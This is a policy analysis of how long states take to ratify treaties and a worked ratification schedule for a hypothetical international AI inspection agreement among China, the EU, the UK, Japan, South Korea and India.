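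The EU often applies agreements provisionally, especially the parts of mixed agreements that fall within its own powers, as it did with the trade agreement with Canada. Provisional application also helps when there is too little time to approve an agreement before it is needed. The EU and the UK finished negotiating their post-Brexit trade agreement on 24 December 2020, a week before it had to take effect. To give the European Parliament time to vote, they applied it provisionally from 1 January to 30 April 2021, including one extension. They also provisionally applied an agreement on protecting classified information, and AI inspectors would need similar rules in place before their first visit.

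A state that has not finished approving a treaty can also keep applying it provisionally after it has entered into force for others, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook (Extracts)*. If a parliament approves the agreement late, its government can therefore apply it in the meantime, provided the government is willing and the country's laws allow it.

### How long states have taken

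| State | Treaty | Signed | End point | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Mediation convention | 30 May 2025 | Standing Committee vote, late June 2025 | About 28 |
| China | WAICO Agreement | 16 July 2026 | Standing Committee vote, 6 November 2026 | 113 |
| EU | Framework Convention | 5 September 2024 | Ratification, 15 May 2026 | 617 |
| India | Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | Ratification, 2 October 2016 | 163 |
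| South Korea | Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | Ratification, 3 November 2016 | 195 |
| Japan | Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | Acceptance, 8 November 2016 | 200 |
| United Kingdom | Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | Ratification, 18 November 2016 | 210 |

The dates for the Paris Agreement come from the United Nations, the environmental law database ECOLEX and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Paris Agreement*. The Chinese figures for the two newer treaties stop at the domestic vote and exclude the time China needed to deposit its ratification.

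China hosted both of the organisations it approved so quickly, and neither treaty put duties on Chinese companies, so these cases don't show that China is generally five times faster than the EU. The two were much closer on the Paris Agreement. China ratified it on 3 September 2016, according to the International Trade Centre's *The Paris Agreement*, 134 days after signing, and the EU took 166 days. All six finished within about seven months, but hardly any of them needed a new law first.

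The same governments took far longer to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required inspections and criminal penalties. China signed it in January 1993 and ratified it 1,563 days later, on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force, according to the OPCW. Japan was the quickest of the five states, at about 32 months. The UK took about 40 months, India 44 and South Korea 51, going by the dates in the OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018).

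Even these figures are too optimistic as a forecast for a contested security treaty, because they include only ratifications that happened. China signed the test ban treaty thirty years ago but has not ratified it, so the table has no duration to list for it. The table also has only one or two cases per state. It can show how fast a government moves once it is willing to ratify, but it cannot predict that willingness.

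### A worked schedule

Suppose governments want the example agreement in force on 1 January 2030 and sign it on 1 October 2027. It enters into force 90 days after China, the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and India have all ratified. Negotiators have moved military sites into a separate protocol, so that the EU can try to join the main agreement without its member states.

The last ratification must arrive by 3 October 2029, 90 days before the agreement is due to enter into force. But the EU, India and the UK need to finish earlier because of elections, which are due in June 2029 for the European Parliament, by the middle of that year in India and by August at the latest in the UK. Unfinished bills lapse when the British Parliament or India's lower house dissolves, and the European Parliament usually holds its last pre-election votes in April. These three therefore have about eighteen months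 from signing, rather than twenty-four.

| State | What can run in parallel | Estimated ratification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Standing Committee approval and a statute on inspections | Late 2028 | An undecided leadership |
| South Korea | Assembly consent and changes to the AI Basic Act | Early 2029 | The Assembly's term ends in May 2028 |
| India | Cabinet approval and a new AI act | Early 2029 | Ratification before the act passes |
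| United Kingdom | An AI bill and the 21 sitting days | May 2029 | An early election |
| EU | Parliament's consent and changes to the AI Act | June 2029 | A referral to the Court of Justice |
| Japan | Diet approval and an implementing bill | August 2029 | A lower house election during the session |

These dates are estimates for governments that want the agreement and start drafting their laws before they sign. In the EU, the AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, while the July 2026 amendment took about eight months. The Commission should have a proposal for the next amendment ready on the day of signing.

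South Korea would do better to wait until June 2028 to ask the National Assembly for consent. Its ministries need three to four months for their review, so without a delay the request would reach the Assembly early in 2028 and probably lapse when the Assembly's term ends that May. The government could use the extra months to prepare the bill, then submit it with the request to the new Assembly.

Japan is likely to finish last. Its bill would probably not be ready for the Diet session that opens in January 2028 and would have to wait for the next one, which ends in June 2029. Japan also normally joins a treaty only once its own law complies, which led to long delays over the cybercrime and organised crime conventions. If it ratified in August 2029, less than two months would remain before the deadline. China is the greater risk, however, because it could leave the agreement unratified for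 years.

If approval by any four of the six were enough, the agreement could enter into force in August 2029, or in September without China. The other governments might not want it to enter into force without China, because they would be opening their laboratories while Chinese ones stayed closed. They would have to decide whether to allow this during the negotiations, when they still hoped China would join.

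A mixed agreement would change the date of entry into force much more. If every EU member state had to ratify and the last one did so about a year after the EU, as Czechia did with the Paris Agreement, the AI agreement would enter into force around September 2030. If ratification went as it has for the Canadian trade agreement, which nine member states had still not ratified ten years after signing, the AI agreement would not enter into force before late 2037.

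Negotiators can avoid this by requiring only the EU's ratification for the main duties and letting military inspections begin in each member state when that state ratifies. The clause should also state how to count the EU. Under the Paris Agreement, the EU's ratification was not counted in addition to those of its member states, whereas under the Framework Convention it counts as one of the five required ratifications.

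### Signs that a state will ratify without the necessary law

A deadline also gives governments a reason to ratify before their laws are ready. For example, India's Cabinet could ratify in early 2029 while the AI bill was still in Parliament, and the bill could then lapse at the election. The agreement would enter into force on time, but Indian officials would have no power to inspect private data centres.

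Other governments can often predict this. One sign is a declaration that does not name a law. The EU's declaration on the Framework Convention names the AI Act, and the draft decision published by EU Monitor would have implemented the convention "exclusively through" that act and other relevant EU law. Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" when it signed, without naming any. It may well have suitable laws, but nobody can check the promise without knowing which measures it refers to.

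Another bad sign is that a government sends the treaty to parliament without a bill and cannot show which existing statute covers each duty. So is a government's failure to choose an authority to receive notifications, or to give that authority a budget. Even a statute that has passed may not be in force. India's chemical weapons act took effect almost five years after Parliament passed it.

The agreement could require each state to submit, along with its ratification, a list of the laws that implement each duty, the dates they take effect and the authority in charge. The entry-into-force clause could then count only ratifications accompanied by this list. The depositary could not judge whether the laws were good enough, but the other parties could read them before they opened up their own laboratories.
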